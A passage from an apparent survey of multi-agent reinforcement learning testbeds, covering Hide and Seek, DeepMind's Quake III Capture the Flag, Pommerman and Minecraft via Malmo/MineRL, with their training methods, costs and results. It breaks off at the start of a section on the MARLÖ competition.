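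Baker and colleagues suggest that the network stores its skills in an entangled form, so further training cannot easily separate them. They suspect that the three better results came from reusing what the network had learned to perceive, and that the other two tests required it to reuse behaviour. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but the results do show that an agent can reliably perform a complicated behaviour in one game without having a skill it can apply elsewhere.

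### What physics and random rooms contributed

A grid could support most of the first four stages. Its designer could add boxes, locks, ramps and a rule that lets an agent on a ramp cross the wall next to it. Agents might then discover the same sequence of shelters, ramps and locked ramps with far less computation. But they could use objects only in ways the designer wrote into the rules.

In a physics engine, the designer specifies shapes, forces and contacts, and the possible uses of an object follow from these. Nobody had to write a rule that let agents ride on boxes, whereas the designer of a grid world would have to think of rideable boxes before adding them. Box surfing is therefore the best evidence that physics added something to the experiment, although it also relied on the unrealistic movement rule.

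Physics also makes familiar actions harder. A ramp helps only if it is close enough to the wall, so an agent with the right plan can still fail. This difficulty may lead agents to learn more precise control, but it also means they need more experience. Baker and colleagues did not train the same agents on a grid, so their results do not separate the effects of physics from the effects of the game's rules.

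The sequence also depended on variation between games. With less randomisation, Baker and colleagues saw fewer stages, and agents sometimes settled on simpler strategies, such as hiders running away with a box as a movable shield. A strategy that relies on one arrangement of rooms can succeed if that arrangement never changes, much as SMAC teams could memorise a sequence of actions.

However, the first four stages do not require random rooms. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports all four in a simpler version with a single room in one corner. The agents, the box and the ramp still started in random positions, so this does not show that agents can reach these stages without any variation.

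The agents also needed far more experience when each had its own lock instead of a team lock, or when the world could contain fewer long boxes, which are useful for building walls. This fits Suarez's view that competition magnifies a curriculum already present in the environment. The agents discovered the strategies themselves, but the designers had supplied the objects those strategies required and a variety of worlds in which they were worthwhile.

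### Replications and faster ways to learn

Mei and colleagues also made the game harder by doubling the area of the map without lengthening the episode, so agents had to search more ground for boxes and ramps in the same preparation time. On the same hardware, agents took almost twice as long to reach stage four. Doubling the hardware halved the training time when CPUs ran the policies, but made little difference when GPUs did. The largest run used over 15,000 CPU cores and 32 A100 GPUs.

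Chen and colleagues reduced the number of games needed by changing where they start. If every game starts from the beginning, seekers rarely find themselves beside a shelter with a ramp within reach. The researchers therefore save situations from earlier games and start 70 percent of new games from one of them. They choose each situation s with a probability proportional to its weight:

w(s) = α × (average change in estimated value)² + variance of the estimates

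One side's gain is the other's loss, so after reversing the sign of one team's estimate, both teams are estimating the same value. The first term is large if their estimates have changed since the last update, and the second is large if the two teams' estimates disagree. Either suggests that the agents still have something to learn from the situation. The constant α sets the relative importance of the two terms.

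A repeated game of rock-paper-scissors shows why this can help. Suppose a player earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row. A player who chooses moves at random does this once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If training starts with the last round and works backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to n. Ramp use is similar because a seeker must complete several actions before it earns any reward.

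In the one-room version, this method needed half as much experience as ordinary self-play to reach stage four. While the seekers were learning to use ramps, it most often chose situations with a seeker close to a wall. This suggests that in ordinary training, agents spend much of their experience getting into useful situations. But this world had only two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, so the saving may differ in the full game. Both Tsinghua studies stop at stage four, so OpenAI's own experiments are the main evidence for box surfing.

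### Open code and MuJoCo's licence

OpenAI published the code for the environment and the five transfer tests, but not Rapid. Mei and colleagues tried to train the agents with existing open-source systems, but none could handle the scale required, so they built and published their own.

MuJoCo was commercial software when the original paper appeared. Researchers at Cardiff University, quoted by TechTalks, said an institutional licence cost at least $3,000 a year, too much for many small teams. DeepMind (2021) announced that it had acquired the engine and was preparing to release the source code. In the meantime, it offered a free compiled version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The source code followed, and the package page for DeepMind's *mujoco 4.0.1*, from 2026, lists the same licence. Researchers can therefore change the physics engine as well as the game, which SMAC's users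 cannot do with StarCraft II.

### Learning from written notes in 2026

*AgentGarten* (2026), by Chi, Miao and colleagues, used a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of training new networks. The model played a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, who took turns. It received only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every five games, it reviewed them and wrote down lessons for the agents in the next round. Its weights stayed the same, so any improvement between rounds had to come from these notes.

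Hiders built shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). OpenAI's original agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison of learning efficiency, because GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of objects and tools. Its training data probably also included descriptions of the 2019 strategies, which were famous by then. The agents still had to carry out the strategies using only images. For example, after one jump fell short, a seeker moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

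The images came from a neural network that turns the simulator's simple shapes into realistic video at about 36 frames per second on one H100 graphics card. At that speed, one card would take about 110 years to produce an image for every agent-step in OpenAI's run to stage four. Images this detailed are practical here only because the model plays few games.

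## Capture the Flag: team play from pixels in a first-person game

Capture the Flag has only four agents in each training world, but they see the game as a human player does, through first-person images. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play it in a modified version of *Quake III Arena*, a commercial shooting game from 1999 (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). The agents beat experienced human players on maps that neither side had seen before. Each agent had its own reward function, which evolved during training to help it win.

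### Four players, five minutes and a new map

Two teams of two play for five minutes, and the team that captures more flags wins. To capture a flag, a player touches it in the opponents' base and carries it home, but the capture counts only if the team's own flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents with a gun-like gadget, and a tagged player returns to their own base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag. The carrier's teammate can then pick it up, or the flag's owners can return it to their base by touching it.

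Jaderberg and colleagues trained their agents two against two and then tested them in teams of one to four, although the comparison by Suarez and colleagues lists the game as three against three.

The map changes from match to match. Indoor maps are mazes of rooms and corridors, with one half a rotated copy of the other so that neither team has an advantage. The researchers also rotated each indoor map by a random amount so that agents couldn't use the sky to find their way. Outdoor maps have hills, rocks and cacti, and are drawn from a set of 1,000.

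Each agent receives 15 colour images per second. Each image has 84 × 84 pixels, or 21,168 colour values, and shows the agent's team, shield and flag status. The agent picks one of 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, tagging and jumping, and the game repeats that action for four frames. A five-minute match therefore takes 4,500 decisions. Agents cannot send messages, and each learns only from its own experience.

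### Rewards that evolve

The result of a match is a poor reward because agents receive it only once in 4,500 decisions, and discounting leaves it almost no weight even a minute before the match ends. Agents trained by self-play on the result alone learned nothing.

*Quake III* also awards points during the match. By default, a player earns 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one and 1 for picking one up. Jaderberg and colleagues listed 13 such events, including unwelcome ones such as being tagged, and gave each agent its own table of rewards for them. Training then worked as follows:

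1. The system chooses a map and one agent from a population of 30. It adds three more agents, favouring those of similar skill, and splits the four into teams at random.
2. During the match, each agent earns rewards according to its own table.
3. After every 100 steps, the system sends each player's experience to a learning program, which adjusts that agent's network to collect more reward.
4. The result of the match updates the agents' Elo ratings, a measure of skill from chess.
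5. From time to time, the system compares an agent with another from the population. If the ratings predict a clear winner, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, reward table and training settings. Most copied values have a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent.
6. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change this way again.

Steps 2 and 3 form an inner loop, which improves the policy π for a fixed reward table w:

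J_inner(π | w) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's reward for it, and E is the average over maps, teammates and opponents. The outer loop, in steps 4 to 6, searches for reward tables and training settings φ that lead to wins:

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the team of π_w,φ wins)

where π_w,φ is the policy that the inner loop produces with w and φ. The outer loop cannot calculate which change to w would help, so it relies on copying and random variation. Jaderberg and colleagues call this *population-based training*.

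To predict a match, they add up the ratings on each team:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_red − R_blue) / 400))

As worded in the paper, the copying rule would make any agent with less than a 70 percent chance of winning copy its rival, even one with a 60 percent chance. Presumably, an agent copies its rival only when the rival has at least a 70 percent chance of winning, which takes a lead of about 74 rating points when each team consists of two copies of one agent.

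When the system picks the other players, it weights each candidate by exp(−18(p − 0.5)²), where p is the first agent's predicted chance of beating it. An equally skilled candidate is about 18 times as likely to be picked as one that the first agent is predicted to beat 90 percent of the time. Agents learn more from close matches because the results are less predictable.

The reward tables changed as the agents improved. Early on, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end of training.

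The researchers chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Evolution adjusted only the sizes of the rewards, since raising or lowering a reward by 20 percent cannot turn it into a penalty. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the announcement of the study's publication in *Science*, therefore understates the help the agents had when it describes them as learning "from a single reinforcement signal per match".

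### The amount of training

Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 games, which is more than four years of continuous play. Together, the 30 agents took 60 billion steps in about 3.3 million matches. Matches ran in parallel across 1,920 processes.

Jaderberg and colleagues do not state the hardware or the training time. If every process had run at the speed of a human match, the matches would have taken about six days, but the processes may have run faster or slower.

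### Matches against people

The human tournament had 40 participants with experience of first-person games. Each played two practice games against scripted opponents and then seven games in random teams with other people and agents. The participants did not know which players were agents and could not talk to each other. All games were on new indoor maps.

On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. No human pair beat two of the best agents, though a human with an agent teammate had a 5 percent chance of beating them. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

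The conditions favoured the agents in some ways, because the humans had played only a few games in this version of *Quake III* and could not speak to their teammates. To look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents, Jaderberg and colleagues brought in two professional games testers, who could talk freely. On a single complex map, the testers were winning consistently after six hours, having drawn maps of the agents' usual routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won 25 percent of matches and drew 6.3 percent, even after 12 hours of practice.

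Faster reactions explain part of the agents' success. On average, the agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing it, while humans took 559 milliseconds. The agents succeeded in 80 percent of their attempts and humans in 48 percent. But humans did better at long range, probably because they saw sharper images. Seventeen percent of the humans' successful tags were at long range, compared with 0.5 percent of the agents'.

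To test how much the agents' tagging accuracy and speed mattered, the researchers cancelled some of their tags in matches against medium-skill scripted players. The agents still won 90 percent of the time with their accuracy cut to 40 percent. Slowing their successful tags to 375 milliseconds made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds they won 85 percent. The test never slowed the agents to the human time of 627 milliseconds.

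For the 2019 version, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay of four decisions. Strong human players won 21 percent of their games against these agents, intermediate players 12 percent and the professional testers 30 percent. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did but captured more flags. These results are better evidence of skill in the game itself. They also suggest that speed had helped the original agents, although the two sets of matches may not be directly comparable.

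### Which parts of the method helped

The full agent, For The Win (FTW), has a network with a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that updates every 5 to 20 steps. The slow part predicts what the fast part will compute, and training penalises large differences between them, which encourages the agent to act consistently over time. The network also has a memory for storing and looking up earlier experiences.

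Jaderberg and colleagues compared FTW with simpler agents. One of their tests was *fetch*, a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can on new maps.

| Agent | Change from the row above | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with *Quake III*'s points as rewards | – | 9 |
| Population with the same points | Other agents as partners and opponents, evolved training settings | 14 |
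| Population with evolved rewards | A separate reward table for each agent | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | Fast and slow parts, memory | 37 |

Every addition helped, and the last helped most. None of these agents had practised fetch. A version without the slow part collected only 30 flags, fewer than the full agent, even though it trained only on fetch. However, the second row adds both varied teammates and opponents and evolved settings, so the comparison with the self-play agent does not show that a population is better than well-tuned self-play.

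The self-play agent that used *Quake III*'s points never reached the level of strong human players. FTW passed average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000.

### Reading the agent's network

To find out what the network had learned about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments in the past, present and near future. They trained a simple classifier to answer the resulting 200 questions from the network's internal activity.

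The classifier scored 91 percent for FTW and 70 percent for the self-play agent at detecting whether both flags were lying away from their bases, where guessing scores 50 percent. The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Some facts ended up in single neurons. Information about whether the agent's teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games, but by about 200,000 games it was concentrated in one neuron that was active only when the teammate held the flag.

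A classifier can show that a network contains information, but not that the agent uses it to choose actions. The agent's memory lookups are more direct evidence of what it uses. Once it had found the entrances to both bases on a new map, it mostly looked up memories from those two places, which would help it navigate between them.

The researchers also sorted two-second pieces of play into 32 groups by similarity. Some groups matched familiar human tactics, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Agents often followed their teammates midway through training, but by the end they had mostly stopped doing so and were cooperating in more complementary ways.

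### The cost of learning from images

The game runs in DeepMind Lab, a platform for first-person tasks built on the *Quake III* engine. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) reports the platform's speed on a desktop with a six-core processor and a Quadro K600 graphics card. One agent moved at random through a maze, so the figures exclude the time needed to run a neural network.

| Image size in pixels | Frames per second, rendered on the processor | Frames per second, rendered on the graphics card |
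|---|---|---|
| 84 × 84 | 200 | 997 |
| 160 × 120 | 87 | 973 |
| 320 × 240 | 27 | 950 |

At the size used for Capture the Flag, a frame took 5 milliseconds on the processor and 1 millisecond with the graphics card. The card took over only the rendering, which must therefore have taken at least 4 of the 5 milliseconds. Most of the work was thus in o, the observation term of the cost formula. Each agent needs its own image, so a match with four players needs four images per step.

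Simulation speed depends greatly on how detailed the images are. Beeching (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, lists a little over 200 frames per second for DeepMind Lab on one processor core and more than 3,000 for ViZDoom, which uses the older and simpler graphics of *Doom*. ViZDoom is therefore about as fast as Neural MMO 2.0, which produces no images. Speed can also change during training because some views in DeepMind Lab take much longer to render than others, and the agent learns to visit different places, according to *Sample Factory* (2020), which presents a fast training system.

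Images also increase the amount of computation the policy needs. FTW has to work out what is in front of it from 21,168 numbers, whereas agents in Hide and Seek receive the positions of at most 17 agents and movable objects. Jaderberg and colleagues gave their agents two extra training tasks, predicting rewards and learning to change what appears on the screen, to help the network form useful internal representations. Faster rendering does not remove this extra work. In the image-based tasks of *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of robot simulations, policy updates became the slowest part of training once a graphics card rendered many images together.

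The study needed images to show that agents can learn team play from what a human player sees. A list of exact positions would also have given the agents another advantage over people, especially at long range. But evolving rewards, matching players by skill and copying better agents don't depend on the type of observation. DeepMind later based part of AlphaStar's training on the same population methods, in a game with no first-person view. Agents in Hide and Seek learned teamwork without images or evolved rewards. The effects of memory probably require agents to see only part of the map, but a list of visible objects would also limit their view. Jaderberg and colleagues did not train agents on such a list for comparison, so the exact contribution of images is unknown.

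### What outsiders can run

DeepMind Lab is public and builds on the open-source version of the *Quake III* engine, so researchers can change the engine as well as write new tasks as Lua scripts. Repeating the Capture the Flag study is much harder. The platform's release notes, DeepMind's *Releases* (2020), list laser-tag levels with one or three opponents but no Capture the Flag level. The only example agent in the repository acts at random, and the repository's instructions mention no trained agents.

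The paper describes the rules, the steps for generating indoor maps and most of the training settings. An outsider could rebuild the game from this description, but would also have to write the training system and find enough computers to run it.

The platform is also ageing. In 2018, Juliani and colleagues criticised its rendering and physics for relying on decades-old technology. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the code's last update as January 2023.

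### XLand and later work

Jaderberg and colleagues later extended their methods to the full version of *Quake III*, with professional maps, more items and other team games. They reported in 2019 that the agents were beginning to challenge the researchers in test matches, but gave no win rates.

DeepMind then moved from one game to a very large number with XLand, a set of first-person worlds built in the Unity engine for up to three players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Each player in an XLand game has a goal made up of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near an opponent, and earns a reward of 1 for every step in which its goal is met.

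XLand kept population-based training but used it to evolve the rules for choosing practice tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for an agent, rather than to evolve reward tables. After training on 700,000 games, an agent could play a version of Capture the Flag it had never seen, with cubes as flags. That version had one player on each side, so it did not test teamwork.

Stooke and colleagues report that each agent used eight of Google's TPUv3 processors and learned from about 50,000 agent-steps per second. At that rate, the two billion steps of one Capture the Flag agent would take about 11 hours, but this is only a rough guide because the two environments differ.

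Few researchers seem to be training teams from first-person game images in 2025 and 2026. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still uses *Quake III* as one of its three examples of first-person games, with *Doom* and Minecraft. Newer projects often keep the game but drop the images. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment to Facilitate Strategic Multi-Agent Planning Research* (Wang, Ustun and McGroarty, 2025) turns a popular team shooter into a simplified simulation for studying strategy. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) reduces Capture the Flag to a network of points. The defenders all follow one fixed policy, and a central controller changes their behaviour by choosing how much of the network each can see.

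Robots that rely on cameras still have to work from images. In *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026), robots have to distinguish allies from enemies in camera images, both in simulation and in the real world. Their policy makes 20 decisions per second, compared with 15 for the *Quake III* agents. Using large, ready-made image-recognition networks with general training led to less accurate actions and fewer hits in this task.

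## Pommerman: four players on a small board

Pommerman has four players, as many as DeepMind's Capture the Flag matches, but uses a small grid instead of first-person images. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) based it on the console game *Bomberman* and proposed it as a common test for multi-agent learning. They gave agents a simple list of what is on the board so that researchers could train them without much hardware. Learning to play is still hard because bombs are a player's only weapon and also the most likely cause of its death.

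### Bombs, walls and hidden power-ups

The board is an 11 × 11 grid with a new random layout in each game. Each player starts in a corner, shut in by walls. Some walls are permanent, but bombs can destroy the wooden ones. At each step, a player can stay put, move in one of four directions or lay a bomb.

A bomb explodes after 10 steps. Flames spread along its row and column, kill any player they reach and set off other bombs. A player starts with one bomb and gets it back after the explosion. Half of the wooden walls hide a power-up that gives the player an extra bomb, longer flames or the ability to kick bombs across the board.

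In the free-for-all variant, each player plays alone and sees the whole board except the hidden power-ups. In the team variant, players in opposite corners are teammates, and each sees only the nearby squares (9 × 9 in the 2018 team competition). A third variant also lets each player send its teammate two words per step from a vocabulary of eight, which allows 64 different messages. A team game ends in a tie if both sides have a survivor after 800 steps.

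These rules take little computation to simulate, but they make planning difficult. Four players with six actions each have 6⁴ = 1,296 joint moves per step. A planner has to look 10 steps ahead to see a bomb's effect, and there are about 10³¹ sequences of 10 joint moves.

### How agents learn not to use bombs

In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often an untrained agent, which acts more or less at random, kills itself if it lays a bomb and then wanders about until the bomb explodes. From a typical starting position, this happens about 40 percent of the time. On an empty board the risk is 16 percent, but in a long corridor only one of 5⁹ (about two million) paths is safe.

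The risk adds up because an agent may need eight bombs just to clear a way to its opponents. If each bomb kills the agent with probability x, then

P(the agent kills itself within k bombs) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

With x = 0.4 and k = 8, this is 98 percent. An agent that survives all eight still has no reward, because the game gives rewards only at the end.

Gao and colleagues scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An agent that lays bombs nearly always loses, while one that never does may survive to a draw. The learning algorithm therefore makes the agent less likely to lay bombs, so it stays in its corner and never learns that bombs can also win games. Its few wins can be misleading too, since opponents often blow themselves up whatever the agent does.

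In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) found that a standard agent gradually stopped laying bombs during training. They counted a draw as a loss, so the agent cannot have stopped in order to secure a draw. In the free-for-all variant they used, a passive agent may sometimes have won because the other three players killed one another.

Gao and colleagues trained agents for five days and 400,000 games against opponents that never moved. The agents never won, even though they received small extra rewards for moving around, collecting power-ups and destroying wood.

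### Getting past the first bomb

One remedy is to forbid fatal moves. Before each step, a program by Gao and colleagues removes any action that would not leave the agent time to reach a square outside the flames, and the network chooses from the rest. With this filter, agents learned to beat the motionless opponents. They then won about 70 percent of team games against SimpleAgent, the scripted player that comes with Pommerman, although they had never trained against it. The filter works because its designers wrote the rules about bombs into it, so the agents did not have to learn them.

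Backplay lets the agent make fatal mistakes but starts games partway through, as Chen and colleagues' method does in Hide and Seek. Training begins within the last 32 steps of a recorded game, and the starting point moves back as training continues until the agent plays whole games. The recording supplies only the starting situations, so the agent has to find its own actions.

Resnick and colleagues analysed a simple case, in which an agent starts M steps from a goal and each move brings it one step closer with probability α. If Backplay moves the starting point back m steps at a time, the experience needed grows as follows:

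ordinary learning: at least M × α^(−M/2)

Backplay: at most (M²/m) × α^(−m)

For M = 40, m = 4 and α = 1/4, the first expression is about 44 trillion and the second about 100,000. Both leave out constant factors, and the proof does not cover Pommerman itself.

In Pommerman, the opponents were three copies of the program that had won a small free-for-all competition in June 2018. With a reward only for winning, ordinary training and training from random points in recorded games both achieved almost nothing. The Backplay agent won at least 80 percent of its games on about half of its 100 training maps. On ten new maps it won 416 of 1,000 games, with win rates per map from 18 to 85 percent. It also learned to lay bombs and kick them at opponents, which the program in the recordings never did.

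Training took 72 hours for about 50 million steps, or only 190 steps per second. All three opponents planned their moves by search, which probably took far more time than running the game. Training against good opponents can therefore be slow even when the environment itself is fast.

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, dealt with the fear of bombs through the reward. Their agents first faced motionless opponents, then opponents that moved, and finally opponents that also laid bombs at random. The reward at each step combined an exploration reward e with the result of the game R:

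r = αe + (1 − α)R, where α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

Here x is the average number of opponents who die in a game, from 0 to 2. An untrained agent kills no opponents, so α is 1 and the agent has no penalty for blowing itself up. α falls to 0.17 at one death per game and 0.02 at two, so the result of the game soon matters most. If the agent does worse against a new opponent, α rises again. A version that reduced α on a fixed schedule stopped improving against the second type of opponent.

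The agents then trained for 200 million steps in a population of five learners and three scripted players. A learner that won less than 45 percent of its games could be replaced by a copy of a stronger one. Opponent selection was meant to favour strong players, but in the paper's example, opponents rated 920, 1,010 and 1,020 had a 30, 35 and 35 percent chance of being selected, which is close to random choice.

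Learning from scratch can still work. *TLeague* (2020), which presents a system for large-scale self-play, reports that a team trained without demonstrations beat both SimpleAgent and Navocado, the best learned team of 2018. Resnick and colleagues had found that standard algorithms could not beat SimpleAgent without very large batches and extra rewards, so the amount of experience may matter as much as the method.

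### Copying a planner that can see everything

Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner*, trained a network to copy a planner that is given the locations of hidden power-ups and simulates 100 possible futures, each 20 steps long, before every move. The network receives only the information available to a player. During training, the network plays and the planner computes what the network should have done in each situation, including those it reached by mistake.

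The planner and the network each then played 400 free-for-all games against three scripted players. The planner won 51.3 percent and the network 23.3 percent, while a fourth scripted player in the same position won 19.2 percent. The network's lead over the scripted player is small enough to be luck, though the network trained on only 500 games. Copying the planner preserved little of its advantage. Hidden power-ups are a small part of the free-for-all game, so the network probably did worse mainly because it could not look ahead.

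### The 2018 competition

The main competition took place at the NeurIPS conference in Montreal in December 2018. According to RBC Borealis, whose team Skynet took part, there were 25 participants. They played the team variant without messages, and each player had 100 milliseconds per move. A player that took longer stood still for that step. Teams advanced by winning two games and were out after losing two rounds. If a game and its replay both ended in a tie, the organisers used a version in which the board shrinks.

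The top three teams all used tree search, which explores possible moves and their consequences. The best two learning-based teams came fourth and fifth. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) describes the method behind the first and third places.

The second-placed team, Eisenach, searched every branch as far as it could, but averaged only two steps ahead even with fast C++ code. Osogami and Takahashi's programs branch for only one step, then simulate a single future for at least 10 steps, long enough for any bomb to explode. In this simulation, every other player simultaneously occupies every square it could reach. This is impossible in the game, but it lets the programs quickly find squares that might become unsafe. They then choose the move that leaves their own team many safe squares and the opponents few.

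Against a version of the third-placed program, dypm, that assumed the other players stood still, the same program won 37 percent of games without pessimism and 78 percent when it assumed the others spread out for three steps.

A knockout competition has too few games to rank teams reliably, so Osogami and Takahashi ran 1,000 more games between each pair of the top five teams. The table leaves out games between copies of the same team. Its last column gives the percentage of games that Huynh and colleagues' 2024 agents won against each team.

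| Place in 2018 | Team | Method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Won by 2024 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HakozakiJunctions | Search | 2,308 | 370 | 1,322 | 5% |
| 2 | Eisenach | Search | 2,326 | 1,122 | 552 | 9% |
| 3 | dypm | Search | 2,617 | 694 | 689 | 30% |
| 4 | Navocado | Learned | 298 | 2,545 | 1,157 | 88% |
| 5 | Skynet | Learned | 112 | 2,930 | 958 | 96% |

The search teams won 87 percent of their games against the learned teams and lost less than 3 percent. Osogami and Takahashi warn that their computer may have suited the learned teams less well than the competition's computer did. But the 2024 agents also lost to search agents, even after much more training.

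The search programs had the exact rules of the game and hand-written measures of a good position, and Pommerman rewards precise calculation over the next 10 steps, so their results do not show that planning is better than learning in general. The learned teams also left most of the time allowed for each move unused. Skynet needed about 3 of the 100 milliseconds, so a team could have combined a network with search.

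### What a tournament measures

Agents can score well against SimpleAgent by exploiting a weakness, as they can against the scripted opponents in Neural MMO. A player that blocks SimpleAgent's way diagonally can trap it beside its own bomb. Agents can learn to win this way without laying any bombs, but the trick fails against other opponents.

Gao, Hernandez-Leal and two colleagues, who also built the action filter, give a clear example in *Skynet* (2019). Their agent, Skynet, won about 70 percent of its games against SimpleAgent. When they changed SimpleAgent to lay a bomb only when a kill was certain, Skynet's win rate fell to about 10 percent, with many draws.

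Tournament entrants don't know their opponents in advance, so they cannot prepare to exploit a particular weakness. They also face time limits, which dypm sometimes exceeded, and unfamiliar conditions, such as the shrinking board, on which Skynet had never trained.

The results are less precise, though. In the competition, Eisenach beat dypm four times and lost once, but in 1,000 later games between them, dypm won 492 and lost 403. The ranking also depends on how ties count, since dypm won the most games and HakozakiJunctions lost the fewest. As in Neural MMO, a single skill rating can hide such differences. The 2024 agents were rated almost equal to dypm but won only 30 percent of their games against it.

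### Old opponents and new players

A second NeurIPS competition, in 2019, let teammates send each other messages. It seems to have been the last official one, and five years later Huynh and colleagues were still testing against entries from 2018 and 2019. Those entries are available as ready-to-run software packages, so comparisons with them are easy to repeat. But because the entries no longer change, researchers can tune an agent to beat them, just as earlier agents learned to beat SimpleAgent.

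Pommerman is open source and written in Python. Boney and colleagues used a faster version in Cython, which compiles Python-like code, and published their experiments. There is also a Java version. The Cython and Java versions both help with search, which has to simulate the game many times for each move.

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used Pommerman to test programming instead of reinforcement learning, by asking language models to write programs that play it. Nearly all the programs failed. Some wandered without laying bombs, some stood still and others blew themselves up. The programs were 100 to 400 lines long, whereas a good human-written player needs about 1,000. The models were those available in 2025 and could not improve their programs after watching them play, so newer models may do much better.

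## Minecraft through Malmo and MineRL: an open world and human demonstrations

Pommerman's board has 121 squares, while Minecraft has a vast, procedurally generated world of cubic blocks. Players dig up the blocks, build with them and turn them into tools, and the game has no single goal. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presented open-source software from Microsoft that lets programs control Minecraft's players. Malmo can put several agents in one world, but most research in Minecraft has used only one. Much of it is about how an agent can learn a task that takes thousands of steps, and how much recordings of human players help.

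### Missions, observations and commands

In Malmo, a researcher describes each experiment in a mission file. One part sets the terrain, weather, time of day and time limit. Another gives each agent a starting position, an inventory, a type of observation and a set of commands. In an example from Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial*, an agent has to cross a field of lava. It loses 1 point for every command it sends and 100 for touching lava, and gains 100 for reaching a blue block.

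The game updates 20 times per second, and Malmo returns a reward, usually zero, at each tick. Observations can include images from the agent's viewpoint, its health and inventory, or the names of the blocks around it. The tutorial says that using the list of names is arguably cheating, because a human player has to recognise blocks by sight.

Commands can move an agent by one block or set its speed. "Move 1" makes it walk forwards at full speed until another command stops it. *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)*, part of the documentation for MOSAIC, a toolkit that connects to Malmo, notes that a learning agent has to discover the stop command for itself.

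Creating a world takes a long time, so Malmo reuses the previous one when it can. Blocks that an agent dug up in one mission may therefore still be missing in the next, which a researcher has to watch for when repeating an experiment.

### One game client per agent

Minecraft's makers designed it for people who each have their own screen. A server keeps track of the world, and every player runs a client program that draws it. Malmo controls the client, so each agent needs its own. According to Microsoft's *Project Malmo Documentation*, the client must open a window and draw the game in it, even if nobody is watching.

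This makes Malmo slow. *Optimizing Minecraft Simulations*, by yhs0602, reports the speed of MineRL, a later version of Malmo, on a computer with an RTX 3090 Ti graphics card. The figures are in agent-steps per second for one agent.

| | 64 × 64 pixels | 640 × 360 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Running and drawing the game | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| The same while training a policy | 44.7 | 30.0 |

The larger image has 56 times as many pixels but slows the game by only 3 percent, so most of the 17 milliseconds per step must go into work that does not depend on image size, such as updating the world and passing messages between programs. At 58 steps per second, Minecraft runs at about three times its normal speed, and a billion steps would take 200 days.

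Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) found a similar speed of 72 steps per second for *MineDojo* (2022), a MineRL-based platform with more than 3,000 tasks. Their own platform, *Craftium*, reached 2,747 steps per second on the same hardware. It uses Luanti, an open-source engine for block worlds written in C++, whereas MineDojo uses the Java version of Minecraft. They could also remove parts of the game that an experiment did not need, while Minecraft users have to simulate the whole game because its code is closed.

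Researchers also cannot simply speed up Minecraft's clock, because the simulation runs in step with image rendering, as the organisers of a MineRL contest explained in a reply to Heinzi in *Using the simulator*. According to MineRL's *Performance tips*, researchers using a server without a screen often rely on a virtual display that renders images on the CPU, which makes the game two to three times slower.

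The separate clients also limit the number of agents. In *MineLand*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested Malmo on a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. One agent needed 3.5 gigabytes, four needed 11.4 and eight needed 18.6. Malmo could not handle more than eight agents. The processor was probably the limit, because eight agents used less than a third of the memory.

The MineLand simulator replaces each client with a single thread inside one program. It ran 32 agents with images and 128 without. With eight agents it used 7.1 gigabytes. Part of the saving came from sending each agent only two images per second and limiting how far it could see.

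### MARLÖ: three games for teams

Malmo's best-known multi-agent test was the MARLÖ competition of 2018. Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, describe its three games:

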